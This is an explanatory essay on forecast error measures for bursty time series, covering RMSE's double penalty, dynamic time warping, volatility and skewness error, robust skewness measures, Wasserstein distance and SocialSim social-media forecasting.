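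The window only helps with shifts smaller than the window. Some of these scores also still favour smooth forecasts. The Fractions Skill Score, for example, compares the fraction of points with an event in each neighbourhood. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) finds that this score is higher for forecasts in which these fractions vary too little.

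Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014) brought the idea to electricity forecasting in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy*. They wanted forecasts that could be used to schedule a battery to charge ahead of a household's peak demand. A forecast that puts the peak an hour early is still useful for this, but a flat line is not. In their made-up example, however, the flat line had the lowest error, at 0.82, compared with 0.99 for a peak at roughly the right time and 1.00 for a peak at a completely wrong time.

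They raised errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them, to put more weight on missed peaks. This reduces the double penalty but does not remove it. In the 24-hour example, the late burst's error is 1.41 times that of the flat line at 10 with squares and 1.19 times with fourth powers.

Their solution, the adjusted error, allows the forecast values to change places before scoring. No value may move more than $w$ steps, and an algorithm finds the permitted order with the smallest error. With $w=1$, the burst at 13:00 has an adjusted error of zero, while a burst at 14:00 gains nothing. They then compared two forecasts with a flat line at the previous week's average, using half-hourly data from 600 British households and shifts of up to 90 minutes:

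| Forecast | Beats the flat line without shifts | Beats it only with shifts | Does not beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day last week | 105 | 270 | 225 |
| Average of past weeks, with peaks aligned | 360 | 208 | 32 |

Without shifts, the flat line did at least as well as a persistence baseline, which uses last week's data as its forecast, in 495 of the 600 households. With shifts, that number fell to 225.

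This is good evidence that the double penalty matters in real data, but the improvement after shifting probably overstates how good the forecasts were. Reordering can't change a flat forecast, so only forecasts that vary can improve, and even a random one would improve somewhat. Haben and colleagues checked for this in three households by measuring how far the values had moved. The large values moved very little in the household with regular habits, but in the most erratic household they moved about as far as under random matching, so much of the apparent improvement there was probably luck. The aligned average also has an advantage because the forecasters built it with the same matching procedure that the score uses.

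### Absolute error and series that are mostly zero

In the opening table, MAE is lower for the flat line at 10 than for the flat line at the mean, while RMSE is slightly lower for the mean. Raising a forecast a little brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below it. The expected absolute error therefore falls until the forecast reaches the median, where half the probability lies on each side. When bursts are rare, the median is close to the quiet level and below the mean. When more than half of the values are zero, the median is zero.

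Intermittent demand is the standard case, for example a spare part that customers buy only now and then. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, simulated a product with a 30 per cent chance of demand in each period and an average of 5 units when demand occurs (one unit plus a Poisson number with mean 4). The average demand is thus 1.5 units per period. The expected errors of two constant forecasts follow directly:

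| Forecast in every period | Expected absolute error | Root of the expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| 1.5 | 2.11 | 2.54 |

The all-zero forecast has by far the lower absolute error. The simulation, with 200 series at each of four lengths, gave the same result. Ebrahim and colleagues used versions of MAE and RMSE that divide by the typical step-to-step change in the past data. The all-zero forecast had the lowest scaled MAE at every length, 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for the average of past demand. But the average of past demand had a lower scaled RMSE than the all-zero forecast, 0.69 to 0.74 compared with 0.79 to 0.83.

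They first found that TimesFM-3, a large forecasting model from Google, had a scaled MAE 22 to 26 per cent below that of the best general-purpose classical method. The all-zero forecast then beat TimesFM-3 too. TimesFM-3 issues the median as its point forecast, and on these data the median is close to zero, so a shop that ordered stock according to it would keep running out. When they replaced the median with the average of the model's nine predicted deciles, leaving the model and its predicted distribution unchanged, its scaled MAE rose from 0.68–0.78 to 0.92–1.00, while its scaled RMSE fell from 0.77–0.81 to 0.69–0.76.

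Kolassa's *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, explains why different error measures favor different forecasts. In Gneiting's simulation, the best forecast is 0.455 times the conditional mean under absolute error and 2.366 times the conditional mean under relative error, which divides each absolute error by the forecast. Under absolute percentage error, which divides by the outcome, the best forecast is as close to zero as the forecaster can make it.

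### What averaging does to skewness

Replacing outcomes with their conditional means can't increase the variance. Skewness follows a different rule, and it can fall, stay the same or rise.

The numerator of skewness is the third central moment $\mu_3$, the average cubed deviation from the mean. With $m = E[Y\mid X]$ as before, it splits into three parts:

$$\mu_3(Y) = \mu_3(m) + E[\mu_3(Y\mid X)] + 3\,\text{Cov}\big(m,\ \text{Var}(Y\mid X)\big)$$

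The forecasts keep only $\mu_3(m)$, the third moment of the conditional means. They lose the average third moment of the outcomes around their conditional means, which is positive if unpredictable bursts go mostly upwards, and the covariance term, which is positive if busy periods are harder to predict than quiet ones. The formula follows from writing the deviation of $Y$ from its overall mean $\mu$ as $(m-\mu)+(Y-m)$ and cubing it. The term $3(m-\mu)^2(Y-m)$ averages to zero, because $Y-m$ averages to zero for any given past. The term $3(m-\mu)(Y-m)^2$ averages to three times the covariance.

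In the earlier example of quiet and busy periods, all of the skewness comes from the covariance between the forecast and the conditional variance, and the forecasts lose it. Quiet periods brought 5 or 15 and busy ones 20 or 40, which gives the outcomes a third central moment of 1,125 and a skewness of 0.54. The perfect forecasts, 10 and 30, are equally common, so they have zero skewness, though they keep 62 per cent of the variance. Because the outcomes are also symmetric around each forecast, only the covariance contributes to the third central moment. The conditional variances are 25 and 100, so the covariance is 375, and three times that is 1,125.

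A small change gives the opposite result. Suppose that 90 per cent of periods are quiet and have outcomes of 5 or 15, while 10 per cent are busy and have outcomes of 45 or 55. The forecasts are 10 and 50, and their skewness is 2.67, compared with 2.10 for the outcomes. The unpredictable part is symmetric and equally large in both kinds of period. It adds to the variance of the outcomes but not to their third moment, so it makes them less skewed than the forecasts.

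In a first-order autoregression with a positive weight on the previous value, the skewness of forecasts across origins equals that of the data. If the shocks in the earlier series $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ come from an exponential distribution shifted to average zero, they have a skewness of 2 and the series has a skewness of 0.61. The best forecast ten steps ahead is 0.35 times the latest value. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change skewness, so the forecasts also have a skewness of 0.61, although their standard deviation is only 35 per cent of the data's. Their third central moment is about 4 per cent of the data's, but skewness divides this by the cube of the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. If the next value depends on several past values, the best forecast is a weighted sum of them, and its skewness generally differs from that of the data.

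Even in the first-order case, the forecasts match the skewness of the data only when they come from many origins at a fixed horizon. Ten forecasts from a single origin form a smooth curve with a skewness of 0.35 if the latest value is above the mean and −0.35 if it is below, whatever the skewness of the data. A mismatch in skewness over a single window may therefore reflect only whether the series was above or below its mean when the forecast was made.

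### Measures that allow for shifts in time

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching them in time to fit each other as well as possible. For outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and forecasts $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the cost $|y_i-\hat y_j|$ of matching each outcome with each forecast value. (Some versions square it.)
2. Start at the pair $(1,1)$, whose total is just its own cost.
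3. For every other pair, add its cost to the smallest total among the neighbouring pairs $(i-1,j)$, $(i,j-1)$ and $(i-1,j-1)$, ignoring any that don't exist.
4. The total at $(n,n)$ is the DTW distance. Tracing the choices backwards shows which values the algorithm matched.

Here are the totals for four hours with a burst of 50 that the forecast puts one hour late:

| | Forecast 10 | Forecast 10 | Forecast 50 | Forecast 10 |
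|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual 10** | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Actual 50** | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **Actual 10** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Actual 10** | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

The distance, in the bottom right corner, is 0 because the algorithm matches the first actual value with both of the first two forecast values. A flat forecast of 10 would have a distance of 40. DTW therefore ranks the late burst ahead of the flat forecast, even though the late burst has a total absolute error of 80 and the flat forecast only 40.

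DTW can be too tolerant of differences in timing and duration. In the 24-hour example, a burst ten hours late also has a distance of 0, and so does a burst at the right time that lasts three hours instead of one. Users can limit how far apart in time matched values may be, or report separately how much stretching the match needed. Haben and colleagues also object that DTW penalizes repeated peaks too little because it merges them, and that it keeps values in their original order, which is too strict for households that do the same things in a different order each day.

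DTW also may not change the ranking of real models much. *TopoCast* (Weerasekara and Wickramanayake, 2026) reports DTW and mean squared error (MSE) for five neural networks on long forecasts of flu-like illness and exchange rates. In each dataset, the two measures rank the five models in the same order.

*BITS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for series with irregularly spaced observations, includes a case study in which MSE and DTW distance ranked models differently. The study plots forecasts for American weather stations. In one plot, Warpformer had a lower MSE than NeuralFlows, but NeuralFlows had a lower DTW distance and followed the local rises and falls better. In the other, APN had a lower MSE than mTAN, but mTAN had a lower DTW distance and caught several sharp changes. Both examples were hand-picked, so they show that the two measures can rank models differently but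 not how often this happens. Across the whole benchmark, different models came first on the two measures, but Yan and colleagues name the same three models as the strongest overall.

TopoCast looks for repeating cycles. It turns a series into a cloud of points, each made up of three values spaced two steps apart, so that a regular cycle traces a loop in space. The algorithm then connects points within a growing distance of each other and records the distances at which each loop appears and fills in. Large, clear loops last longest. The structural score compares the forecast with the data on four quantities: the number of loops, the longest lifetime, the total lifetime and how evenly the lifetimes are spread. It divides the smaller value by the larger for each quantity, then takes the geometric mean of the four ratios. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A second version multiplies this score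 by the overlap in time between the strongest loops in the forecast and the data.

Weerasekara and Wickramanayake tested both versions on an artificial heartbeat signal:

| Forecast | MSE | Structural score | Score with timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | 0.011 | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Amplitude cut to a quarter | 0.008 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| One beat missing | 0.002 | 0.936 | 0.825 |
| Shifted by half a beat | 0.032 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

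The smoothed signal has about a third of the MSE of the shifted one, although it has lost its sharp peaks. The structural score detects the smoothing but not the shift. When timing is included, both forecasts score zero, so that version doesn't distinguish a signal with no peaks from one with perfect peaks at the wrong time. A user needs to see both scores.

In real data, models with the same MSE could have different scores. On 48-step forecasts for an electricity transformer, three networks with an MSE of 0.12 had timing-adjusted scores of 0.42, 0.21 and 0.01. The results for exchange rates, which have hardly any regular cycles, are harder to interpret. The network with the lowest MSE scored at or near the bottom because its forecasts contained too many loops, 18.5 on average at 48 steps compared with 4.7 in the data. But the count includes loops of almost any size, so small wiggles can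 lower the score. The method also handles isolated bursts poorly. The single burst in the 24-hour example creates no loop, and the timing-adjusted score excludes windows where the data have no loops.

A simpler option for a series with one main peak a day is to score the peak's size and timing separately. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) describes a competition that did this and also gave a separate score for the shape of demand in the five hours around the peak. In the 24-hour example, the late burst has the right size but is one hour off, while the flat line at 10 is 90 per cent too low. The flat line has no peak hour to score, and the method would need extra rules for days with several bursts or none.

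## Volatility error and skewness error, defined and tested

Dynamic time warping and the adjusted error still match individual forecast values with outcomes. Volatility error (VE) and skewness error (SkE) drop the matching. Each one summarises the outcomes over the window in a single number, does the same for the forecast, and takes the difference:

$$\text{VE} = |\sigma(y)-\sigma(\hat y)|$$

$$\text{SkE} = |G_1(y)-G_1(\hat y)|$$

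Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the window, and $G_1$ is the adjusted Fisher–Pearson coefficient, which is ordinary skewness with a correction for sample size:

$$G_1 = \frac{\sqrt{n(n-1)}}{n-2}\times\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar x)^3}{s^3}$$

In this form, $s$ is the standard deviation computed with $n$ as the divisor. Ng and colleagues give the same formulas, except that their $G_1$ omits the cube. *Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models* (Mubang and Hall, 2022) describes both measures in words and applies them to 24-hour windows.

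Six made-up values are enough to work through the arithmetic:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 6 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Forecast | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

1. Both rows have a mean of 10. The actual values deviate from it by −4, 0, 8, 0, 0 and −4, and the forecast values by −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 and −2.
2. The squared deviations average 16 for the actual values and 4 for the forecast. The standard deviations are therefore 4 and 2, and VE is 2.
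3. The cubed deviations average 64 and 0. Dividing by the cubes of the standard deviations gives a skewness of 1 and 0.
4. The correction for six values is $\sqrt{30}/4 = 1.37$. $G_1$ is therefore 1.37 for the actual values and 0 for the forecast, and SkE is 1.37.

Using the standard deviation that divides by $n-1$ in this formula gives 1.04 instead of 1.37. *Measuring Skewness* (Doane and Seward, 2011) prints an equivalent formula that does use $n-1$, and Excel's SKEW function uses that version. Some other software, such as Stata, omits the correction, according to *Speaking Stata* (Cox, 2010). Whether the correction is included can't change which of two forecasts has the lower SkE in a given window, because it multiplies every skewness by the same number. It matters when comparing windows of different lengths or checking a result against a published one.

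### Tests of volatility error

RMSE already contains VE. Since $\sigma_f^2+\sigma_y^2$ equals $\text{VE}^2 + 2\sigma_f\sigma_y$, the earlier formula for the mean squared error becomes

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar f-\bar y)^2 + \text{VE}^2 + 2\sigma_f\sigma_y(1-r).$$

None of the three terms can be negative, so VE is never larger than RMSE. If a forecast's RMSE is a tenth of the data's standard deviation, its standard deviation must be within 10 per cent of the data's. The two measures can conflict badly only when the errors are about as large as the natural variation in the series. In the opening eight-hour example, the flat line's MSE of 175 is entirely $\text{VE}^2$, while the jagged forecast's MSE of 400 comes entirely from the last term. Because a flat forecast's $\sigma_f$ is zero, its VE equals the data's standard deviation, but bad timing adds nothing to its MSE.

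VE is in the units of the data, so busy series dominate any average. In the main results of Ng and colleagues, VE ranges from 0.14 to 18,309 posts an hour. If we average ARIMA's VE over their six datasets, the Venezuelan Twitter data contributes 97 per cent of the total.

Ng and colleagues deal with this by dividing each model's VE by the sum of all the models' VEs on the same dataset. This removes the units, but a model's score now depends on which other models are in the comparison. Take two series and three models with these VEs:

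| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Series 2 | 30 | 10 | 160 |

With only A and B in the comparison, A's average share is 0.54 and B's is 0.46, so B wins. Adding C changes the averages to 0.20 and 0.28, so A wins, although neither forecast has changed. C's huge error on the second series makes the difference between A's and B's shares there negligible.

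The amplitude ratio, $\sigma(\hat y)/\sigma(y)$, avoids this problem because it involves only one model. Dividing VE by $\sigma(y)$ is almost the same, but the result can't exceed 1 for a forecast that varies too little and has no limit for one that varies too much. The logarithm of the ratio has the same magnitude whether the forecast has half or double the spread of $y$, but it is infinite for a flat forecast.

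The VE doesn't show whether a forecast varies too little or too much. If the actual standard deviation is 20, forecasts with standard deviations of 10 and 30 both have a VE of 10. Reporting the actual and forecast standard deviations easily fixes this. The direction of the error matters most for the persistence baseline, whose VE is the size of the change in the data's own standard deviation from one block to the next. A large VE for that baseline can mean that the series has become either less or more volatile.

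VE and SkE do not measure whether a forecast's values are in the right order or at the right level. Both are zero for any reordering of the true values, such as a week of hourly values sorted from lowest to highest, which has no daily rhythm. Adding 1,000 to every forecast value leaves both unchanged. VE is also zero for a forecast that is a mirror image of the data, with a dip for every peak, although SkE would be nonzero if the series is skewed.

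VE is the absolute error in predicting the window's standard deviation. Gneiting showed that expected absolute error is lowest when the prediction is the median, so expected VE is lowest for any forecast whose standard deviation equals the median of the standard deviations that the coming window might have.

VE can itself favour forecasts with too little variation. Suppose 60 per cent of weeks are quiet, with a standard deviation of 5, and the other 40 per cent contain a burst, with a standard deviation of 50. If the forecaster can't tell which kind is coming, predicting a quiet week every time, with a standard deviation of 5, gives the lowest expected VE, 18. A forecast with the average standard deviation, 23, has an expected VE of 21.6.

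The other is that the variation can be unrelated to the data. In the autoregression from earlier, the conditional mean forecast over a ten-step window has an average variance of 0.03, compared with 0.27 for the realised path. A forecaster could make up the difference by adding an arbitrary zigzag. If the zigzag is uncorrelated with the conditional mean, it adds 0.24 to the expected MSE, and the RMSE rises from 0.79 to 0.93, still well below the persistence baseline's 1.14. If the forecaster sets the size of the zigzag so that the total standard deviation is at the median, no forecast has a lower expected VE. A low VE and a fairly low RMSE together are therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about the fluctuations.

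### Tests of skewness error

**Flat forecasts.** A constant series has no defined skewness, so SkE can't be calculated for a completely flat forecast, which is the kind it should expose. If an evaluation program silently skips the undefined windows, a model's average SkE will leave out its flattest forecasts. The skewness of a nearly constant forecast is defined, but it may come only from rounding errors in the last decimal place.

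Because skewness doesn't depend on scale, a forecast that barely varies can still match it. In the 24-hour example, where the value is 100 at noon and 10 otherwise, a forecast of 10.09 for 13:00 and 10 for every other hour has an SkE of zero. Its RMSE is practically the same as that of the flat line at 10. Matching the skewness can therefore leave RMSE almost unchanged, whereas matching the standard deviation usually raises it a lot. A low SkE is easy to achieve on its own and is informative only when the amplitude is also about right.

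A single value can cause a large skewness error. A week of 168 hourly values that alternate between 90 and 110 has a standard deviation of 10 and a skewness of 0. Changing one of the 110s to 300 raises the standard deviation to 18.3 and $G_1$ to 7.6. A forecast that still has 110 for that hour and is exactly right for the other 167 gets an SkE of 7.6. *A robust measure of skewness* (Brys et al., 2004) investigates a replacement for the usual skewness coefficient because of this sensitivity to single values.

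The effect of one extra burst also depends on how many there are already. The next table shows $G_1$ for a week in which every hour has the same value except for some burst hours of equal height:

| Burst hours in the week | $G_1$ | Change from one more burst hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.96 | −3.88 |
| 20 | 2.37 | −0.09 |

If the actual series has one burst hour and the forecast has two, SkE is 3.88. If the actual series has 20 and the forecast has 21, SkE is 0.09. Both forecasts have one burst hour too many, but SkE is about 45 times as large in the first case.

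**Window length.** The first row of that table is also the largest value that $G_1$ can have over 168 hours. Cox, who credits a 1944 proof by Wilkins, gives the limit for uncorrected skewness as

$$|g_1| \le \frac{n-2}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

and a series reaches it when all of its values are equal except one. Multiplying by the correction for sample size turns the limit into exactly $\sqrt n$. So $G_1$ can't exceed 4.9 over 24 hours or 13.0 over 168 hours, and SkE can't exceed twice those values. A single burst in an otherwise constant series always has a $G_1$ of $\sqrt n$, whatever its height. The same burst thus gives a skewness of 4.9 if the forecaster scores that day alone and 13.0 if the window is the whole week. An SkE of 3 is most of the available range for a daily window whose forecast has no skewness, but less than a quarter of it for a weekly one.

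### Sampling error

Two windows from the same unchanging process will differ in skewness by chance. For $n$ independent values from a normal distribution, Mantalos (2010), in *Three Different Measures of Sample Skewness and Kurtosis*, gives the variance of the uncorrected skewness as

$$\text{Var}(g_1) = \frac{6(n-2)}{(n+1)(n+3)}.$$

After the correction, the standard deviation of $G_1$ is 0.47 for 24 values and 0.19 for 168. This agrees with the ranges that Doane and Seward list as containing 90 per cent of normal samples, which are ±0.73 for 25 values and ±0.32 for 150. If we treat $G_1$ as roughly normal, the average SkE between two independent windows is about 0.53 for windows of a day and 0.21 for windows of a week. A persistence baseline would have this average error even if the distribution never changed.

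Neighbouring hours in real series are usually correlated, so 168 hours contain less information than 168 independent values. For a normal first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, the standard large-sample formula multiplies the variance of the sample skewness by $(1+0.9^3)/(1-0.9^3)$, or 6.4. The standard deviation over a week rises from 0.19 to about 0.47, the same as for a single day of independent values.

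Heavy tails make sample skewness even less reliable. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values from a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a lower bound and a long upper tail. The distribution's true skewness was 6.18, but the sample skewness averaged 2.62, with a standard deviation of 1.09 and a range from 0.47 to 6.73. For normal samples of this size, the standard deviation of the skewness would be 0.33. In a more extreme version, the true skewness was about $8\times10^{31}$, while no sample of 50 can have an uncorrected skewness above 6.86.

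The milder of these two cases is plausible for social media or river flow, and two of its windows would often differ in skewness by more than 1 purely by chance. Chance also affects VE. The variances of Cox's lognormal samples averaged 4.8 with a standard deviation of 7.4, so the measured spread varied greatly from one sample to the next.

Joanes and Gill (1998) compared three common versions of sample skewness, and Mantalos reports that $G_1$ had the largest variance of the three for every distribution they tried. Doane and Seward cite the same study in favour of $G_1$ because it had a small mean squared error in samples from skewed distributions. These findings are compatible because the correction in $G_1$ moves the estimate further from zero, which adds scatter but offsets some of the downward bias that Cox found. The correction doesn't affect the ranking of forecasts over one fixed window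 length, as it changes all the SkEs by the same factor.

A small gap in SkE between two models on one window is therefore weak evidence. The persistence baseline is a useful comparison because its SkE is the difference in skewness between two stretches of real data. If that baseline typically has an SkE of 1.5 on some series, a model's SkE of 1.2 on a single week means little.

### Both measures on the 24-hour burst

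The actual series has a standard deviation of 18.0 and a $G_1$ of 4.9. The first and third forecasts below are the ones that RMSE ranked in what most people would call the wrong order:

| Forecast | RMSE | VE | SkE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every hour | 18.4 | 18.0 | undefined |
| 10, with 10.09 at 13:00 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Burst of 100, one hour late | 26.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burst of 100, ten hours late | 26.0 | 0 | 0 |
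| Burst of 55, one hour late | 20.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Burst of 100 at noon and 13:00 | 18.4 | 6.9 | 1.7 |

In the main comparison, VE ranks the late burst far ahead of the flat line, as its users want. SkE adds nothing because it is undefined for the flat line and zero for almost everything else.

The forecast in the last row has the burst at the right time and height, but an hour too long. For most purposes it is the best forecast in the table, yet it does worse on both VE and SkE than the forecast with the burst ten hours late. This is because the late forecast still contains exactly the right set of values, while the longer burst adds one high value too many. Nobody should choose between forecasts on these two measures alone if timing matters at all.

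### Other measures of lopsidedness

**L-skewness** uses differences between sorted values instead of cubes. Each possible trio of values has a gap between its upper two values and a gap between its lower two, and the second is subtracted from the first. L-skewness is a third of the average of these differences, divided by half the average distance between pairs of values. For the numbers 9, 10, 11 and 40, the differences average 21, a third of which is 7. Half the average distance between pairs is 7.83, so the L-skewness is 7 / 7.83, or 0.89.

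L-skewness lies between −1 and 1, whatever the window length, and its bias is usually small even in samples of 20. Cox mentions this family of measures as an alternative for people who distrust ordinary skewness. In the alternating week with one hour at 300, L-skewness is 0.18, compared with 7.6 for $G_1$. Like $G_1$, it is undefined for a flat forecast and doesn't depend on scale. A single burst in a constant series puts it at its maximum of 1, whether the burst is 11 or 1,000.

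**The medcouple** takes every pair of one value above the median and one below, and compares their distances from the median. If the upper value is 6 away and the lower one is 2 away, the pair's score is $(6-2)/(6+2) = 0.5$. The medcouple is the median of these scores, and it also lies between −1 and 1. Brys et al. show that it has a breakdown value of 25 per cent, so up to a quarter of the data can be wildly wrong without making the result meaningless.

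The medcouple's resistance to extreme values is a strength when those values are measurement errors, but here they are often the bursts that the forecaster is supposed to predict. In the alternating week, the medcouple is 0 with or without the hour at 300, so a forecast that missed the burst would get a perfect score. The medcouple is also meant for continuous data. In the 24-hour example, 23 of the 24 values equal the median, so the result depends almost entirely on the rule for handling ties.

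**Pearson's second coefficient** is three times the difference between the mean and the median, divided by the standard deviation. Doane and Seward want to revive it for teaching because students can see what it means, though they find it detects skewness less well than $G_1$. It also measures something slightly different from $G_1$, so the two can rank the same pair of series in opposite orders. When the burst in the 24-hour example lasts two hours instead of one, Pearson's coefficient rises from 0.61 to 0.89, while $G_1$ falls from 4.9 to 3.2.

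There are many other ways to estimate skewness. *Robust measures of skewness and kurtosis for macroeconomic and financial time series* (Bastianin, 2019) compares the bias and RMSE of twelve estimators of skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) on simulated data from nine distributions. Bastianin observes that most economists still use the ordinary moment formulas, even though these are very sensitive to outliers. For forecasts of bursty series, I would not treat robustness as the deciding criterion. L-skewness seems the better compromise because it still responds to bursts, but a single burst can't dominate it so easily.

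### Comparing whole distributions

A forecaster can compare the sorted values directly instead of summarising each series in one number. A **quantile comparison** sets, say, the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of the forecast against those of the outcomes. It shows where the distributions differ, in which direction, and by how much in the units of the data. In the 24-hour example, it would show that the flat line at 10 is right for most of the distribution and wrong only at the top. The extreme percentiles are noisy because, over 168 hours, fewer than two values lie above the 99th percentile.

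The **Wasserstein distance** condenses this comparison into one number. Sort the outcomes and the forecasts separately, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and average the absolute differences:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_{(i)}-\hat y_{(i)}|$$

Here $y_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest outcome and $\hat y_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest forecast. In the six-value example, the sorted outcomes are 6, 6, 10, 10, 10, 18 and the sorted forecasts are 8, 8, 8, 12, 12, 12. The differences are 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 6, so $W$ is 2.67.

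The distance is zero only if the forecast contains the same values as the outcomes, in any order. It therefore detects errors in level, spread and lopsidedness together, and it is defined for a flat forecast. Sorting both series pairs their values with the smallest total difference, so $W$ can't exceed MAE, and MAE minus $W$ is the error that comes from having the values in the wrong order. The flat line at 10 has an MAE and a $W$ of 3.75, so none of its error comes from order. The late burst has an MAE of 7.50 and a $W$ of 0, so all of its error comes from order.

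The Wasserstein distance shares two weaknesses with VE. It is in the units of the data, and it is zero for any reordering of the true values.

### Measures that depend on order

The simplest remedy for the reordering problem is to compare the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes, $y_t-y_{t-1}$. It is 0 for the steady ramp from 1 to 8 and 4.4 for the reordering 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5, which VE and SkE can't distinguish from the ramp. This comparison doesn't check whether the jumps come at the right time, so a forecaster can satisfy it with an arbitrary zigzag whose changes have the right standard deviation.

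The **burstiness coefficient**, which the physicists Kwang-Il Goh and Albert-László Barabási proposed, works on the gaps between single events and not on hourly totals. If the gaps have mean $\mu_\tau$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\tau$, it is

$$B = \frac{\sigma_\tau-\mu_\tau}{\sigma_\tau+\mu_\tau}.$$

$B$ is −1 when events come at perfectly regular intervals, about 0 when they come at random at a constant rate, and close to 1 when long silences separate dense clusters. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 minutes have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, so $B$ is 0.2. Like $G_1$, $B$ has a maximum that depends on sample size. Cox cites a proof that the standard deviation of $n$ non-negative values can't exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ times their mean, which limits $B$ to 0.33 for five gaps and 0.5 for ten. The coefficient suits a Hawkes process, but it can't score an ARIMA forecast of hourly totals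 without invented times for the posts within each hour. It also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, so it doesn't show whether short gaps follow other short gaps.

Mubang and Hall use a third measure, which they call Normalized RMSE, to compare timing without requiring an exact match. They replace each series with its running total, divide by the final total so that both curves end at 1, and calculate the RMSE between the curves. If a burst is late, the curves differ only for the length of the delay.

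Here are four of these measures on the 24-hour burst. The first three columns show the difference between forecast and outcomes:

| Forecast | L-skewness | Spread of changes | Wasserstein distance | Normalized RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every hour | undefined | 26.5 | 3.75 | 0.08 |
| 10, with 10.09 at 13:00 | 0 | 26.5 | 3.75 | 0.08 |
| Burst of 100, one hour late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Burst of 100, ten hours late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
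| Burst of 100 at noon and 13:00 | 0.09 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.05 |

Only Normalized RMSE ranks these forecasts sensibly, with the long burst first, then the slightly late burst, the flat lines and the very late burst. But dividing by the total removes the scale, so a forecast with ten times the actual number of posts in every hour would have a Normalized RMSE of zero.

### What to report beside VE and SkE

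Most of the problems above go away if a reader can see a few more numbers:

- **The two standard deviations and the two skewness values**, and not only the differences. These show the direction of each error and let readers calculate the amplitude ratio.
- **The correlation and the mean error.** Together with the two standard deviations, they determine the RMSE exactly, and the correlation exposes an arbitrary zigzag. The Kling–Gupta efficiency, a score from hydrology, combines similar ingredients in one number.
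- **The window length, and the number of windows in which SkE was undefined.** If there are any, the average SkE should come with the VE for those same windows.
- **The persistence baseline's scores over many origins**, as a guide to how much the spread and skewness of the data change by themselves.
- **The Wasserstein distance next to MAE**, to separate wrong values from wrong order.
- **A measure that depends on order**, such as the spread of step-to-step changes or Normalized RMSE.

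If there is room for only three numbers besides the RMSE, the best choices are probably the mean error, the amplitude ratio and the correlation. They are more stable than skewness, and together they identify forecasts that are too smooth, too variable, or variable by the right amount but at the wrong times. When the purpose of the forecast is to predict the bursts, it is worth adding skewness, preferably calculated over long windows and many forecast origins.

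## How baselines compare on both measures in social media forecasts

The practice of measuring volatility error together with skewness error comes from SocialSim, a programme in which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded simulators of online behaviour. In *Modeling information diffusion in social media*, Iamnitchi, Hall and colleagues (2023) explain that their team's simulator had to use past data to list future events one by one, each with a user, a message, an action such as a retweet, and a time. Twice a year, DARPA tested the simulators on data that the teams had not seen. The team learned that a forecast with an almost perfect average percentage error can still show "totally unrealistic patterns".

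Mubang and Hall built a simulator called VAM (Volume Audience Match) for this programme. Its first part forecasts three hourly series for the next 24 hours: posts, returning users and new users. It uses 72 sets of decision trees, one for each combination of hour and series. The second part assigns the posts to users. When they tested VAM on tweets about the Venezuelan political crisis of 2019, they sometimes found that a standard method had the lower RMSE although VAM's line looked more like the data. Mubang (2022), in *Social Media Time Series Forecasting and User-Level Activity Prediction with Gradient Boosting*, gives two examples, both from a topic labelled "maduro/narco". The standard method is AR, a version of ARIMA that uses only past values:

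| Series | Model | RMSE | MAE | VE | SkE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, 1 March | AR | 89.4 | 68.4 | 62.6 | 2.12 |
| Posts, 1 March | VAM | 97.0 | 70.5 | 22.1 | 1.84 |
| Returning users, 27 February | AR | 47.8 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 1.20 |
| Returning users, 27 February | VAM | 58.7 | 42.4 | 14.5 | 0.11 |

Squared VE makes up almost half of AR's MSE in both examples and about 5 or 6 per cent of VAM's. So AR's errors came largely from the wrong spread, and VAM's from the wrong level or timing. Both examples are hand-picked, though. Over the whole test period, VAM had a much lower RMSE than AR (675 against 1,174), so the two measures usually favoured the same model.

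### A week of hourly forecasts

DARPA scored Ng and colleagues' forecasts against the persistence baseline, while reviewers of their papers kept asking for a comparison with ARIMA. The team therefore included both in a larger comparison of baselines, along with a Hawkes process and a simple average of the ARIMA and Hawkes forecasts.

Their data cover three political contexts: the Venezuelan crisis, the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor (a programme of Chinese-funded roads, ports and power projects) and China's Belt and Road projects in East Africa. They took five topics from each context and counted Twitter and YouTube posts separately, which gives 30 series. They trained the models on about 52 days of data, used the following week to choose ARIMA's settings, and tested on the week after that, forecasting all 168 hours from a single origin.

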